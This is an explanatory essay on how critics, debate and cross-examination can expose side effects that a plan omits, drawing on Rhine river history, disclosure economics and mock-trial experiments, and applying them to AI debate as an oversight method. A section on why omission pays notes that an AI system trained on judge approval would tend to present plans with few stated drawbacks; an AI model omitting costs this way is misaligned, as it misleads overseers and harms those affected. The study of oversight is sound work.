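# Using critics and cross-examination to expose side effects that a plan leaves out

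## What a plan can leave out, and who might notice

Adversarial review checks a plan before anyone acts on it. The *proposer*, a person or AI system, writes the plan and wants it approved. The *critic*, a different person or AI system, has the job of finding faults in the plan, including what it leaves out. The *judge* reads the plan and any criticism, then decides on the plan, and often knows less about the subject than the other two. Courts have long tested people's claims this way, and AI researchers have proposed testing AI systems' plans in the same way.

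Finding what a plan leaves out is the hardest part of the critic's job. An *omission* is a consequence that would matter to the judge's decision but is missing from the plan's text. A judge who decides by reading the plan cannot take it into account.

Suppose a city asks for a plan to reduce flooding, and the proposer suggests straightening the winding upper river so that high water runs off quickly and no longer stands in the streets. The plan correctly gives the new channel's route, the cost, the farmland gained and the number of houses that will stay dry, but it doesn't mention a smaller town downstream. The river's bends and the meadows beside them hold water back and release it over several days. The straight channel will carry the same water to the town sooner and over a shorter time, so the town's flood peaks will be higher.

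Human cases like this one are relevant to AI. *Writeup*, a progress report on AI debate research, argues that if non-experts can find a way to make experts give helpful answers, a similar mechanism could train AI systems on tasks that people cannot evaluate directly. If no mechanism works on human experts, that is a bad sign for the AI version too.

### Why leaving things out pays

A judge might score a plan by adding up the benefits it lists and subtracting the costs it lists. If the expected damage to the downstream town is 30 million, including a paragraph about it lowers the plan's score by 30 million. Deleting the paragraph restores the score but does nothing to protect the town. If the city chooses among twenty plans by how well they read, the winner will tend to be one with few stated drawbacks, whether its author hid the others or never thought of them. An AI system rewarded in training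 for plans that judges approve will also tend to produce plans with few stated drawbacks, whether or not it intends to hide any.

Manchuliantsau (2026), in *Win by Silence*, works out the size of this reward for one common way of scoring a plan, in which the plan is a chain of stages. Each stage has a cost *c* and a probability *p* of success, and it leads on to later stages with a combined value *R*. The value of the plan from that stage onward is then −*c* + *pR*. Now delete the stage from the text and let the stage before it lead straight to what follows. The score changes by

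*P* × [*c* + (1 − *p*) × *R*],

where *P* is the probability of getting as far as the deleted stage.

An honest version of the river plan might include a stage for digging storage basins to protect the town. If the basins cost 20 million, the city has a 0.8 chance of getting the land for them, and the finished scheme is worth 100 million, then the plan from this stage onward is worth −20 + 0.8 × 100 = 60 million. Leaving the stage out raises that value to 100 million. Half of the 40 million gain comes from omitting the cost of the basins, and half from omitting the risk that the land deal fails. If the earlier stages have a 0.9 chance of success, the omission raises the whole plan's score by 0.9 × 40 = 36 million, even though the river and the town's need for basins haven't changed.

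Removing a risky stage can instead make a plan look worse if the later stages are a large enough net loss (below −*c*/(1 − *p*)), because the chance of stopping early had reduced the expected loss from those stages. But people seldom propose plans whose later stages are projected to lose money. Manchuliantsau is developing a commercial product against this kind of omission, which is a reason for care with his wider claims, but the algebra takes three lines and anyone can check it. It assumes that the judge scores only what the plan includes, whereas a hydrologist reading the shortened plan might well notice that the basins are missing.

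Most judges are not hydrologists, and for them an omission is harder to catch than a lie. If the proposer had falsely written that the scheme would not raise flood levels downstream, a suspicious judge could have sent that claim to an expert. When the plan leaves the subject out, the judge can confirm that every line is true and still learn nothing about the effect on the town. To find the gap, the judge has to think of the right question unaided, out of the many one might ask about a river. The plan's silence is little help, because a plan for a river with no town below it would not mention a town's flood peaks either. Automated judges may do no better. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of medical answers, warns that such harms may be invisible to automated evaluation.

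### Withheld and unforeseen side effects

A side effect that a plan leaves out is *withheld* if the proposer knows about it and *unforeseen* if the proposer does not. The plan looks the same to the judge in either case.

Both have ordinary causes. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), an essay on why large projects so often disappoint, observes that people who plan, or who favour plans, have an interest in downplaying obstacles, and that planners may pay too little attention to secondary effects. It also mentions motivated reasoning, which makes the two kinds of omission harder to tell apart. If a proposer half suspects trouble downstream and for that reason never runs the calculation, the effect is unforeseen by the definition above, because the proposer does not know the answer. The town might still judge the proposer more harshly than that term suggests.

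The river example has a real counterpart on the Upper Rhine, which engineers straightened between 1817 and 1876. The project's best-known advocate, the Baden engineer Johann Gottfried Tulla, argued in *The Rhine from Basel to Mannheim* (1822) that rivers in cultivated countries should as a rule be canals, and that drainage, navigation and the safety of riverside property all required regular beds. According to *Water retention*, by the International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine (ICPR), the Upper Rhine is now 82 kilometres shorter, flood waves travel from Basel to Karlsruhe in 23 hours instead of 64, and flood crests are higher. The ICPR attributes the faster, higher floods to straightening together with dikes and the loss of floodplain, so the figures don't show the effect of Tulla's project alone.

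Bernhardt (2020), in *Die Oberrheinkorrektion, ihre Umweltfolgen und der Mythos um Johann Gottfried Tulla*, writes that everyone involved, above all the engineers, understood that a straighter bed and faster runoff would unleash the force of the water in a risky way. In September 1818 Tulla himself warned a Bavarian colleague against going too fast, because the river would carry too much gravel from the new cuts into the lower reaches. After a flood in 1824, many people became convinced that flood flows had risen below the works. This history shows how a proposer can be well placed to know of a side effect that falls on somebody else. It doesn't prove that Tulla left the danger out of his plans, since he could have known of it and disclosed it.

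A slower effect of the same works was much closer to being unforeseen. The faster river dug into its bed, and the groundwater beside it sank. As late as 1885 Max Honsell, a successor of Tulla, forecast that the falling water levels would do no lasting harm. By 1927 the head of Baden's waterways had to concede that one stretch of the bed had dropped by more than four metres, and around 1930 farmers near Istein had to irrigate land that their predecessors had worked to drain. Honsell believed his forecast, so more candour from him would not have helped.

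Pressure on the proposer, such as a penalty for concealment or a hard question under oath, can bring out a side effect the proposer is withholding, but not one the proposer doesn't know about. Someone has to investigate to find the unknown ones, so the distinction matters when designing a review.

### Four ways to arrange the criticism

With a single critic, the proposer submits the plan, the critic writes objections, and the judge reads both. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) starts from this idea, suggesting that people who supervise an AI system could ask the same system, or a separate one, to point out flaws in any action it proposes. The judge no longer has to think of the question about the town and only has to recognise a good answer, which is usually easier. A great deal depends on how much the critic is paid and for what, because a critic on a flat fee has little reason to spend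 a week studying flood tables.

In a *debate*, two parties with opposed rewards argue before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version for AI systems, in which two agents receive a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements, and a human judges the exchange. The reward is *constant-sum* (usually called "zero-sum"), so whatever one party gains, the other loses. OpenAI illustrates the procedure with a choice of holiday. One agent recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the traveller had not considered. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until it reaches a claim that the judge can assess. In the city's case, the opponent might argue for a rival plan that stores floodwater on the upstream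 meadows. Every fault in the straightening plan helps the rival plan, so the opponent has a reason to look for harm downstream.

In *cross-examination*, one party questions its opponent and can use the answers against it. The rival's advocate might ask the proposer how long a flood wave takes to reach the town today, and how long it would take once the new channel is built. The proposer can no longer stay silent without consequences. An honest answer discloses the effect, while a false one gives the judge a specific claim to check. If the proposer has never worked it out, the honest answer is "I don't know", which a sensible judge would want to hear before approving the channel. This only works if the opponent knows enough to ask the question.

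In *judge-led questioning*, which inquisitorial courts use, the judge questions the parties. The judge has no stake in either side, which removes one source of distortion, but may not know that flood waves take time to travel. Broad questions help a little. A judge can ask "Who would be worse off if the city did this?" without knowing any hydrology, and a proposer who is hiding something has to decide on the spot whether to lie. Inventing a detailed lie under questioning is hard. When OpenAI staff played an informal picture-guessing version of debate, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the player who had to lie. But a proposer who did not foresee a side effect will answer the broad question sincerely without revealing it.

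### Three conditions for exposure

Whatever the arrangement, a critic will expose an omitted side effect only if the critic knows about it, gains by pointing it out, and can convince the judge that it is real.

What a critic knows depends partly on expertise and partly on position. A hydrologist may be able to work out the flood peaks from first principles. People in the downstream town may know their river very well but have no way to predict how a channel fifty kilometres away will affect it.

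On the Rhine, the people with an incentive to object were often those who stood to lose from the work. Bernhardt explains that contemporaries saw each cut through a bend as moving the danger of flooding from one village towards another and taking land from the second village. Knielingen, which stood to lose from one cut, resisted so fiercely that the digging went ahead under military protection. Experts inside the water authority had less incentive to object. Karl Kupferschmid, a leading engineer there, flatly contradicted Honsell's forecast in 1927, and taking such positions isolated him among Baden's hydraulic engineers.

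Getting the judge to see the truth is a separate problem. A city councillor can understand a fall in travel time from 64 hours to 23. A claim that rests on a computer model is much harder to settle when the proposer's own expert disputes the model. OpenAI hopes that debate can narrow such disputes to a claim simple enough for a person to assess, but concedes that people might be poor judges even then.

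One can put rough numbers on the river case. They are illustrative, and no study stands behind them. Say the critic has a 0.8 chance of knowing that the channel will raise the town's flood peaks. Given that the critic knows, there is a 0.9 chance that speaking up pays and that the critic therefore speaks. Given that the critic knows and speaks, there is a 0.7 chance that the judge comes to see that the claim is true. The chance of exposure is then

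0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50.

Each of the three factors looks respectable, and yet the town's problem stays hidden about half the time.

The three factors can be multiplied even if the conditions are not independent, because each factor is conditional on the ones before it. This affects the estimates. Perhaps nine critics in ten would gain by raising an objection, but the few who understand flood waves mostly work for firms that hope to dig the channel. Among critics who know of the effect, the figure might be 0.5, which lowers the product to 0.28. A critic may also share the proposer's blind spot, which lowers the 0.8, or may know of the effect and stay silent, which lowers the 0.9. The product leaves out *false alarms*, objections that sound like flaws to the judge but are not. If a critic predicts disaster downstream of every project, the judge will have little reason to listen, even though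 the critic is right about this one.

Whether 0.50 is good enough for the city depends on whether the proposer knows about the omission. Suppose the proposer gains 10 if nobody notices that the plan leaves out the town, and loses 30 if the critic exposes it. Concealment then benefits the proposer on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in four, so a critic who succeeds half the time would deter a proposer who knows about the flood peaks and makes this calculation. The risk of exposure can't deter a proposer who has never heard of the flood peaks, so the plan will still leave out the town.

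## When opposed parties reveal everything: the Milgrom–Roberts model

Economists have worked out conditions under which this kind of concealment fails completely. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional view that competition between interested parties brings out every relevant fact. In their model, the parties try to sway a decision-maker with *verifiable* information, which the decision-maker can check. A party can withhold a fact but cannot pass off a false one, so the model suits a plan that is accurate but incomplete. The basic model covers only side effects that a party knows about and withholds, because it assumes that the parties know the facts from the start.

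### How silence gives a proposer away

A proposer can fail to hide the damage even when there is no critic. Suppose the damage to the downstream town is 0, 1, 2 or 3, in tens of millions, and the judge considers the four figures equally likely. The proposer knows the figure and wants the judge's estimate to be as low as possible. The proposer can prove the exact figure, make a vaguer but true statement, such as "no more than 2", or not mention the damage.

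If the judge responds to silence by assuming the average damage, 1.5, a proposer whose channel does damage of 0 or 1 will want to prove it, because proof lowers the judge's estimate. A judge who expects this will infer that only proposers with damage of 2 or 3 are still silent, and will raise the estimate for silence to 2.5. A proposer with damage of 2 then does better by proving it too. Only proposers with damage of 3 are left, so the judge can treat silence as an admission of 3. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

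Vague statements unravel in the same way. "No more than 2" is true if the damage is 0, 1 or 2, but a proposer with a 0 or a 1 would have said so, so the judge takes the statement to mean 2. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the example of a sceptical buyer who reads "not more than 30% fat" on a food label and assumes exactly 30%, the worst the words allow.

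Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, had already proved the result for a salesman and a buyer, using a short argument about averages. In the river example, the proposer can prove the true damage, and so will never let the judge's estimate exceed it. A rational judge who understands the proposer's strategy is also right on average. Estimates that are never too high can be right on average only if they are never too low, so the judge's estimate always equals the true damage.

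### What the judge has to know

According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the relevant variables and what the interested party wants.

Someone who is informed about the variables knows to ask about downstream damage. The judge in the example had a list of possible figures and was waiting for one, but a councillor who has never thought about the town won't notice that anything is missing. Milgrom acknowledged that his proof takes verification to an extreme, since in effect it lets the buyer check a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggested, but did not pursue, a harder model in which the buyer can't verify how many facts the salesman holds. That model is much closer to the situation of someone reading a plan.

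A judge can't make up for this by presuming the worst about everything a plan doesn't mention, because no plan mentions everything and the judge would reject them all. A judge's attention is limited too. Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of facts, fewer than the salesman has, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. The buyer infers that the missing facts are no better than the worst one reported, but never learns how bad they are. If a river plan has room for ten consequences out of thirty, the city may learn just as little about the other twenty.

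The judge must also know what the proposer wants. Otherwise the judge can't tell which reading of a vague statement is worst for the proposer. A firm that hopes to dig the channel will hide high damage figures, while an official who privately wants the scheme to fail will hide low ones. Mezzetti (2020) shows in *Manipulative Disclosure* that when the decision-maker is unsure of the direction of an expert's bias, some experts can manipulate the decision to get the outcome they like best.

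Even a well-informed judge may not get full disclosure if the only choices are yes and no. The unravelling began because a proposer with damage of 0 gained by standing out from one with damage of 1, and that gain disappears if both would be approved anyway. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies decision-makers with a limited set of actions, a restriction that can let a lone party withhold some facts. In the river case, suppose the judge approves any channel whose expected damage is 1 or less. Proposers with damage of 0, 1 and 2 could all state "no more than 2". The average among them is 1, so a perfectly rational judge approves them all, including the channel with damage of 2, which a fully informed judge would have stopped. A judge could prevent this with a firm policy of reading "no more than 2" as 2, since proposers with less damage would then have to prove it.

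### A trusting judge and two informed parties

An opponent can do much of this work for the judge. Suppose a critic speaks for the rival plan of storing floodwater on the upstream meadows, and gains whenever the judge's estimate of the damage goes up. The critic and the proposer both know the true figure. The judge is trusting and believes whatever either side proves, but otherwise sticks to a first guess.

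Suppose the judge guesses 1. The critic will prove the true damage if it is 3, and the proposer will prove it if it is 0, so the guess stands only if it is right. A vague statement doesn't help either side for long. If the critic proves "at least 1" and the judge takes this to mean 2 when the truth is 1, the proposer has a reason to produce the exact figure. A judge who has never thought about the town has in effect guessed 0, and the critic will correct that whenever the channel does any damage. This judge doesn't need to know in advance that flood peaks exist or what each side wants.

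As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the requirement, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition between them can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication.

Opposition also helps with the yes-or-no problem. If the decision-maker were told only "no more than 2", the critic would prove that the number is 2. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) has a general result of this kind for decisions between two options, where evidence is free and a party can prove anything true. Competition never makes the decision-maker worse off, and it makes the decision-maker strictly better off if a lone party would sometimes have won approval for something the decision-maker would rather reject.

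Milgrom and Roberts reach the same favourable conclusion when the judge is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. If the judge is about to make a choice that is worse for the parties as a group than the one full disclosure would produce, at least one party would gain from revealing the facts. But this depends on who counts as a party. If the downstream town has nobody at the hearing, its losses don't give any speaker a reason to mention them.

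Competition alone is generally not enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. If two contractors bid to dig the same channel, each will attack the other's price, but neither will mention the flood peaks, because both lose the work if the city cancels the scheme. A trusting judge will still believe that the damage is 0 after hearing both. Milgrom and Roberts find that, outside their favourable cases, only competition and sophisticated scepticism together are enough.

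Constant-sum rewards don't guarantee that advocates will reveal a harm common to both plans. Suppose the rival wants to build dikes along the city, which would also push the flood on to the town. If the channel and the dikes each do damage of 2, proving it doesn't change the comparison, so neither advocate gains by raising the subject. If the dikes do damage of only 1, their advocate can gain by proving the difference. The designer of such a hearing therefore has to ask whether the parties are opposed on this particular fact, because general rivalry doesn't ensure that they are.

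### When a party may not know

The models so far assume that both parties know the damage. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces a separate line of models, in which the audience is unsure whether a party has anything to disclose, to Ronald Dye's 1985 work. In *On Evidence in Games and Mechanism Design*, Dekel (2016) summarises the result for a seller who has perfect evidence of quality with some probability and otherwise has none. Sellers with good enough evidence show it, while those with weaker evidence stay silent so that buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who have none.

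The cut-off depends on how the judge reads silence. In river terms, call the judge's estimate after silence *s*. An informed proposer speaks if the damage is below *s* and keeps quiet if it is above *s*. For the judge to be right on average,

*s* = the average damage among proposers who have no figure or have a figure above *s*.

If the proposer has a figure half the time, there are eight equally likely cases, four damage levels with a figure and the same four without. If informed proposers hide a 2 or a 3, the silent cases are 0, 1, 2 and 3 without a figure plus 2 and 3 with one, and their average, *s*, is 11/6, or about 1.83. This is consistent, because proposers who know the damage is 2 or 3 do better by staying silent, while those who know it is 0 or 1 do better by revealing it. Silence helps those with serious damage even when the judge understands exactly what they are doing. If the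 proposer has a figure 80% of the time, the same calculation gives *s* = 2.25, so a proposer with damage of 2 now reveals it and only damage of 3 stays hidden. Proposers reveal more as they become more likely to have a figure, and they reveal the worst damage last.

Hyun Song Shin's 1994 work has a similar result for experts. *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (2023) reports his finding that telling the whole truth is never part of an equilibrium in his setting, because an informed expert can claim to be uninformed. The judge can't tell whether a proposer who says "we have no estimate for the town" is hiding one.

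### What a critic's silence proves

A critic who gains by proving harm has no reason to hide it, but may not know about it. The judge then has to decide how reassuring it is when a critic raises no objection.

Take 1,000 plans, of which 300 would do serious harm. For each harmful plan there is an 80% chance that the critic knows of the harm, and a critic who knows always proves it. The critic exposes 240 of the harmful plans and says nothing about the other 60. The critic also says nothing about the 700 harmless ones. Out of 760 plans that draw no objection, 60 are harmful, which is about 8%. As a formula, with *p* for the prior chance of harm and *k* for the chance that the critic would know of it,

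risk after silence = *p*(1 − *k*) / [*p*(1 − *k*) + 1 − *p*] = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 0.08.

Silence from this critic is good evidence, since it cuts the risk from 30% to 8%. It proves safety only if *k* is 1, as in the basic model. The remaining risk is about 2% when *k* is 0.95 and about 18% when *k* is 0.5.

The value of *k* should be the critic's chance of knowing about this kind of harm. An accountant might spot 80% of the cost overruns in river plans but only 10% of the flood effects. After the accountant's silence, the risk of serious flood damage is still about 28%, hardly lower than before. The value should also fit the plans the critic actually sees. If the critic tends to miss the same things as the proposer, *k* is lowest for the plans where the proposer has overlooked something.

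When neither side offers anything about the town, the judge should consider that the proposer would have shown any proof that the plan was harmless, just as the critic would have objected to any harm it could show. Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, in *Strategic Information Revelation when Experts Compete to Influence*, study a judge facing several experts who cannot lie and who may or may not be informed. A proposer and a critic can both be experts of this kind. Suppose the proposer has proof for 80% of the harmless plans and shows it. That removes 560 of the 700 harmless plans from the silent group and leaves 140. The 60 harmful plans that the critic missed are still there, so 60 of the 200 plans in the group are harmful, or 30%, the same share as at the start.

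### When facts are hard or costly to prove

Claims about a plan's side effects are mostly forecasts, and nobody can show at a hearing how a forecast will turn out. It took decades for events on the Upper Rhine to refute Honsell's forecast. Beforehand, a critic can usually prove only some of the facts behind a forecast, such as the length of the new channel or the speed of a flood wave in a similar river. The judge still has to trust someone's reasoning from those facts to the side effect.

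*Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) relaxes the rule against false statements. Two equally informed parties with conflicting interests report to a decision-maker who must choose between two alternatives. They may misreport, but larger distortions reduce their payoffs more. Misreporting occurs in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the decision-maker still always chooses correctly, but these depend on sudden jumps in the decision-maker's beliefs that Vaccari considers implausible. In the equilibria he finds more credible, the decision-maker learns the truth only some of the time.

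When one alternative is much better than the other for the decision-maker, both parties tell the truth, because a party would lose more than it could gain by telling a lie large enough to change the decision. If the channel would plainly ruin the town, opposed experts should agree that it would. But if it would make floods only somewhat worse, the choice is closer, and the judge may get two conflicting reports and have to conclude that the truth lies somewhere in between.

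Proof also costs money, so some parties will keep quiet even if their figures are fairly good. If it costs 1.2 to prove the damage, a proposer with damage of 2 won't pay, because moving the judge's estimate from 3 to 2 is worth only 1. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models managers who disclose to a market, and shows that full disclosure remains possible if and only if no manager would be worse off paying to disclose than letting the market assume the worst.

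Hiring more critics doesn't necessarily solve this. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that under some conditions, parties who must pay to disclose treat each other's disclosures as substitutes, so each reveals less when the other reveals more. The audience can then be worse off with an additional party. A city that hires a second critic and makes both pay for their own flood studies could learn less than it would from one.

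### Competition in the laboratory

Unravelling requires a lot of reasoning from everyone involved, and experiments can check whether people do it. In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) tested this with 173 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Nottingham. In the simpler version, a sender received a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then reported the number, or guessed it if the sender had stayed silent. Receivers earned more for accuracy, and senders earned more the higher the receiver's report, so a sender would want to hide a low number.

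In the competitive version, each receiver faced two senders with separate numbers. The receiver guessed both numbers and picked a preferred sender. The computer then paid only one sender, choosing the preferred one with 75% probability. Everyone played 30 rounds, with no feedback between rounds. Theory predicts that senders will reveal every number except possibly 1.

| Sender's number | Revealed, one sender | Revealed, two competing senders |
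|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

With competition, senders disclosed significantly more of the 2s, 3s and 4s, but still fell well short of full disclosure. Those who held a 2 still hid it more than half the time.

The receivers were too trusting in both versions. With one sender, the hidden numbers averaged 1.85 and the receivers guessed 2.29 on average, so a sender with a 2 got a better guess on average by hiding it. With two senders, the hidden numbers averaged 1.62 and the guesses averaged 2.23, so the receivers' error grew. Seeing one sender's number next to the other's silence did not make them more suspicious. Receivers who had solved at least one of three reasoning puzzles held more accurate beliefs about what silence meant, which fits the theory's requirement that receivers be sophisticated.

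Competition worked because receivers could choose between senders. When only one of the two revealed a number, receivers preferred that sender about 97% of the time, so senders had a reason to reveal even though nobody interpreted silence correctly. Receivers also earned more under competition. Part of this gain came from avoiding silent senders, and when Sheth removed that advantage from the comparison, the remaining gain was only marginally significant (p = 0.054).

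The earlier results that Sheth reviews are mixed. In an auction experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, buyers came to assume the worst as the sessions went on. Penczynski and Zhang found that competition between sellers increased disclosure, but buyers did not allow for the sellers' selectiveness and were no better off. Outside the laboratory, Jin found that health maintenance organisations in relatively competitive areas became less likely over time to disclose their quality through a national body. Sheth suspects that they could compete on other things, such as price. Competing proposers may likewise have easier ways to win than disclosing side effects.

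None of this tests a critic directly. Each of Sheth's senders knew only their own number and could not expose the other's, so they resembled two rival proposers. In experimental courts, by contrast, two opposed parties have faced the same hidden fact. The Nottingham receivers still guessed too high, even though they had an advantage over most people who read plans. A blank on the screen marked each number a sender had hidden, so the receivers always knew that something was missing.

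## Hidden facts in experimental courts

A court can search for a hidden fact in two ways. In the adversarial procedure of English and American courts, the parties handle the evidence and cross-examination, while in the inquisitorial procedure of continental Europe, the judge leads the questioning. A city could use either procedure for its hearing on the river plan, and experiments with mock trials give some idea of which would be more likely to reveal the danger to the downstream town.

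Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). Each mock trial had two parties and a referee, who played the judge. One party, "Mr. Right", deserved to win. The other, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose and knew a fact that would discredit his case. The researchers compared how well each procedure brought out that fact and how accurately the referee decided.

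In the adversarial trials, the parties had complete control over finding and presenting the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial trials, the referee controlled both the inquiry and the decision, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result.

### Who holds the decisive fact

When only Mr. Wrong knew the discrediting fact, judge-led questioning revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. When the researchers also gave Mr. Right a clue to what the fact was, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

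A likely reason is that advocates need some hint of a hidden fact before they can ask about it. Suppose the proposer's engineers have calculated the new flood peaks at the downstream town but not disclosed them. The critic could use those results but has never thought about the town, and so spends the hearing on the price of farmland. Open questions are risky for an advocate because the answers may help the other side. A judge who leads the questioning knows no more about the town than the critic does, but has no case to lose and can ask every engineer what else they calculated.

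Suppose a technician mentions to the critic that the proposer's engineers took readings at a gauge in the town. The critic can ask what the readings were for, who has the results and how the new channel would change them, and keep pressing if the answers are vague. A judge who never heard the technician's remark may not ask these questions. In a judge-led hearing the critic could pass the remark on, but a witness usually has to wait to be asked the right question.

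The clue can reveal much less than the hidden fact. A city could supply one by making the proposer give the critic a list of every measurement and computer model used to prepare the plan. Seeing a file named after the town might be enough. Requiring the list would move the hearing from the situation in which advocates did worse to the one in which they did better, and it would place little burden on an honest proposer.

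In both versions of the experiment, though, Mr. Wrong knew the fact. The results therefore apply to withheld side effects, not to unforeseen ones.

### What the judge should infer when nothing comes out

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Hyun Song Shin (1998) compared a judge who hears two interested parties with a judge who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as they are. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better, because the judge can place the burden of proof on one of the parties and so learn something even from a hearing in which neither side proves anything.

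As a simpler example than Shin's model, suppose half of all river plans are harmful. The proposer can prove that a harmless plan is harmless 80% of the time, and the critic can prove that a harmful plan is harmful 40% of the time. Neither side can prove anything about 60% of the harmful plans and 20% of the harmless ones, so a judge who hears no proof should suspect harm. The best rule is to put the burden of proof on the proposer and reject any plan the proposer hasn't proved harmless. The judge then decides correctly on all the harmful plans and 80% of the harmless ones, or 90% overall.

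A judge who investigates alone might discover the truth 60% of the time, the average of 80% and 40%, and guess the rest of the time. Half the guesses will be right, so this judge is correct in 60% + 20% = 80% of cases.

The ten-point difference comes entirely from the inference the first judge draws from silence. If that judge tossed a coin whenever neither side had proof, the judge would decide correctly on 70% of harmful plans and 90% of harmless ones. That averages 80%, no better than the lone investigator.

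Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns. Each further improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the one before, which isn't true of the judge's own information. In the example, raising the critic's success rate from 40% to 80% wouldn't change how many decisions are right, because the judge already rejects the plans on which both sides are silent. Above 80%, every improvement helps, because the judge can put the burden of proof on the critic and approve those plans instead. A city with a fixed budget for flood studies might therefore do better to make one side very well informed than to split the money evenly, provided the judge knows which side that is.

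Other models are less favourable to advocates. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the neutrality of an ideal inquisitor. In their model, the adversarial judge relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while the inquisitor takes the average of a sample. Neither procedure is better in every case.

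Suppose five studies estimate the rise in the town's flood peak at 10, 20, 20, 30 and 70 centimetres. The proposer shows the judge the lowest estimate, the critic shows the highest, and the judge settles on the midpoint, 40. An inquisitor who averages all five gets 30. A single outlier can badly mislead a judge who sees only the two extremes. But if the studies' errors are spread evenly over a fixed range, the midpoint of the extremes tends to be more accurate than the average.

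Shin's argument also depends on judges drawing the right conclusion from silence, and people in experiments often don't. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that when a mock trial failed to reveal the decisive fact, judges did not reason as Shin had assumed. Those in adversarial trials were more likely than those in inquisitorial trials to split the amount at stake equally between the parties.

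*Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (Block and Parker, 2004) used part of the data from the original experiment. Shin's theory predicts that adversarial judges will be more accurate when one party is better informed than the other, but in the trials where the fact stayed hidden, the inquisitorial judges were more accurate. Perhaps they learned something from the way a party dodged their questions, while the passive adversarial judges heard only what the advocates chose to bring up. The preference for equal division fits a different theory, by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in which competition between advocates leads to moderate outcomes and a single inquirer leads to extreme ones.

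Compromise is a poor response to a plan that leaves out a side effect. A city council that hears two confident advocates and no decisive evidence may approve a channel half as long, which will still send water to the town downstream faster than before. If the council can't follow Shin's reasoning case by case, it could set the burden of proof in advance with a rule that rejects any channel whose proposer has produced no study of the river below the works. The council would have to know that such a study is relevant, but one person who understands rivers could write the rule for many later hearings.

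Earlier experiments found that the adversarial procedure can also reduce the effect of a decision-maker's initial bias, whether or not it reveals hidden facts. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller had claimed this, and Thibaut and colleagues tested it in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972) by having either two opposed advocates or one person present the facts. The initial bias had less effect on the decision when two people presented. A councillor who has just read a persuasive plan may likewise need to hear contrary facts from a second speaker before taking them seriously, though that speaker has to know the facts in the first place.

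### What questioning adds, and what it can spoil

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but soon added that a lawyer could also use it to make the truth look false. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) note that there is little theory or evidence on how cross-examination works, and they model both effects mathematically.

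Fluet and Lanzi's model, like the disclosure models in economics, allows parties to withhold evidence but not to forge it. The judge doesn't know whether a party has shown all its evidence or only the favorable part. Questioning helps the judge estimate how likely it is that the proposer is holding something back, but it doesn't directly show whether the channel is harmful. If questioning could detect concealment without error, nobody would have any reason to conceal evidence. Fluet and Lanzi assume that it can't, because advocates have limited skill and time and the subject may be complicated.

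Their main numerical example can be applied to the river. The channel is equally likely to be good or bad on balance, and the city rejects it unless the evidence favours it. One piece of evidence always exists, say a study of flooding in the city, and it is right 70% of the time. Half the time there is also a second piece, a study of the whole river, which is conclusive. Each side decides how much to spend on searching, and a side whose search succeeds finds all the evidence that exists. A proposer who finds a favourable city study and an unfavourable river study will submit only the first. If the critic's search also succeeds, the critic will submit the river study.

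Without questioning, the proposer's search succeeds about 86% of the time and the critic's about 50%. Suppose the judge receives a favourable city study and the critic offers nothing in reply. On the example's figures, there is about a 13% chance that the proposer is hiding an unfavourable river study. The judge's confidence in the channel is about 61%, lower than the 70% the city study would justify by itself but high enough for approval.

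Now the critic may question the proposer. Concealers are more likely than honest proposers to fail the questioning by giving answers that look bad, but some honest proposers will fail too. The critic wants as many proposers as possible to look guilty, and can choose how broadly its questions cast suspicion. The judge will ignore the result if nearly everyone fails, so the critic's best strategy is to broaden the questions until the judge is only just willing to reject a proposer who fails. In the example, 85% of concealers and 44% of honest proposers then fail. Because honest proposers are much more common, about 71% of those who fail have hidden nothing.

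When a proposer fails, the judge's confidence in the channel drops to exactly 50%, so rejecting these plans is wrong as often as approving them would have been. Because of the questioning, the judge wrongly rejects good channels instead of wrongly approving bad ones, but makes no fewer mistakes.

Both sides also search for less evidence when they expect questioning. The critic can now win by making the proposer look evasive, so has less reason to look for the river study. The proposer has less reason to search because questioning may discredit even good evidence. As a result, the judge sees less evidence and makes more mistakes than without questioning.

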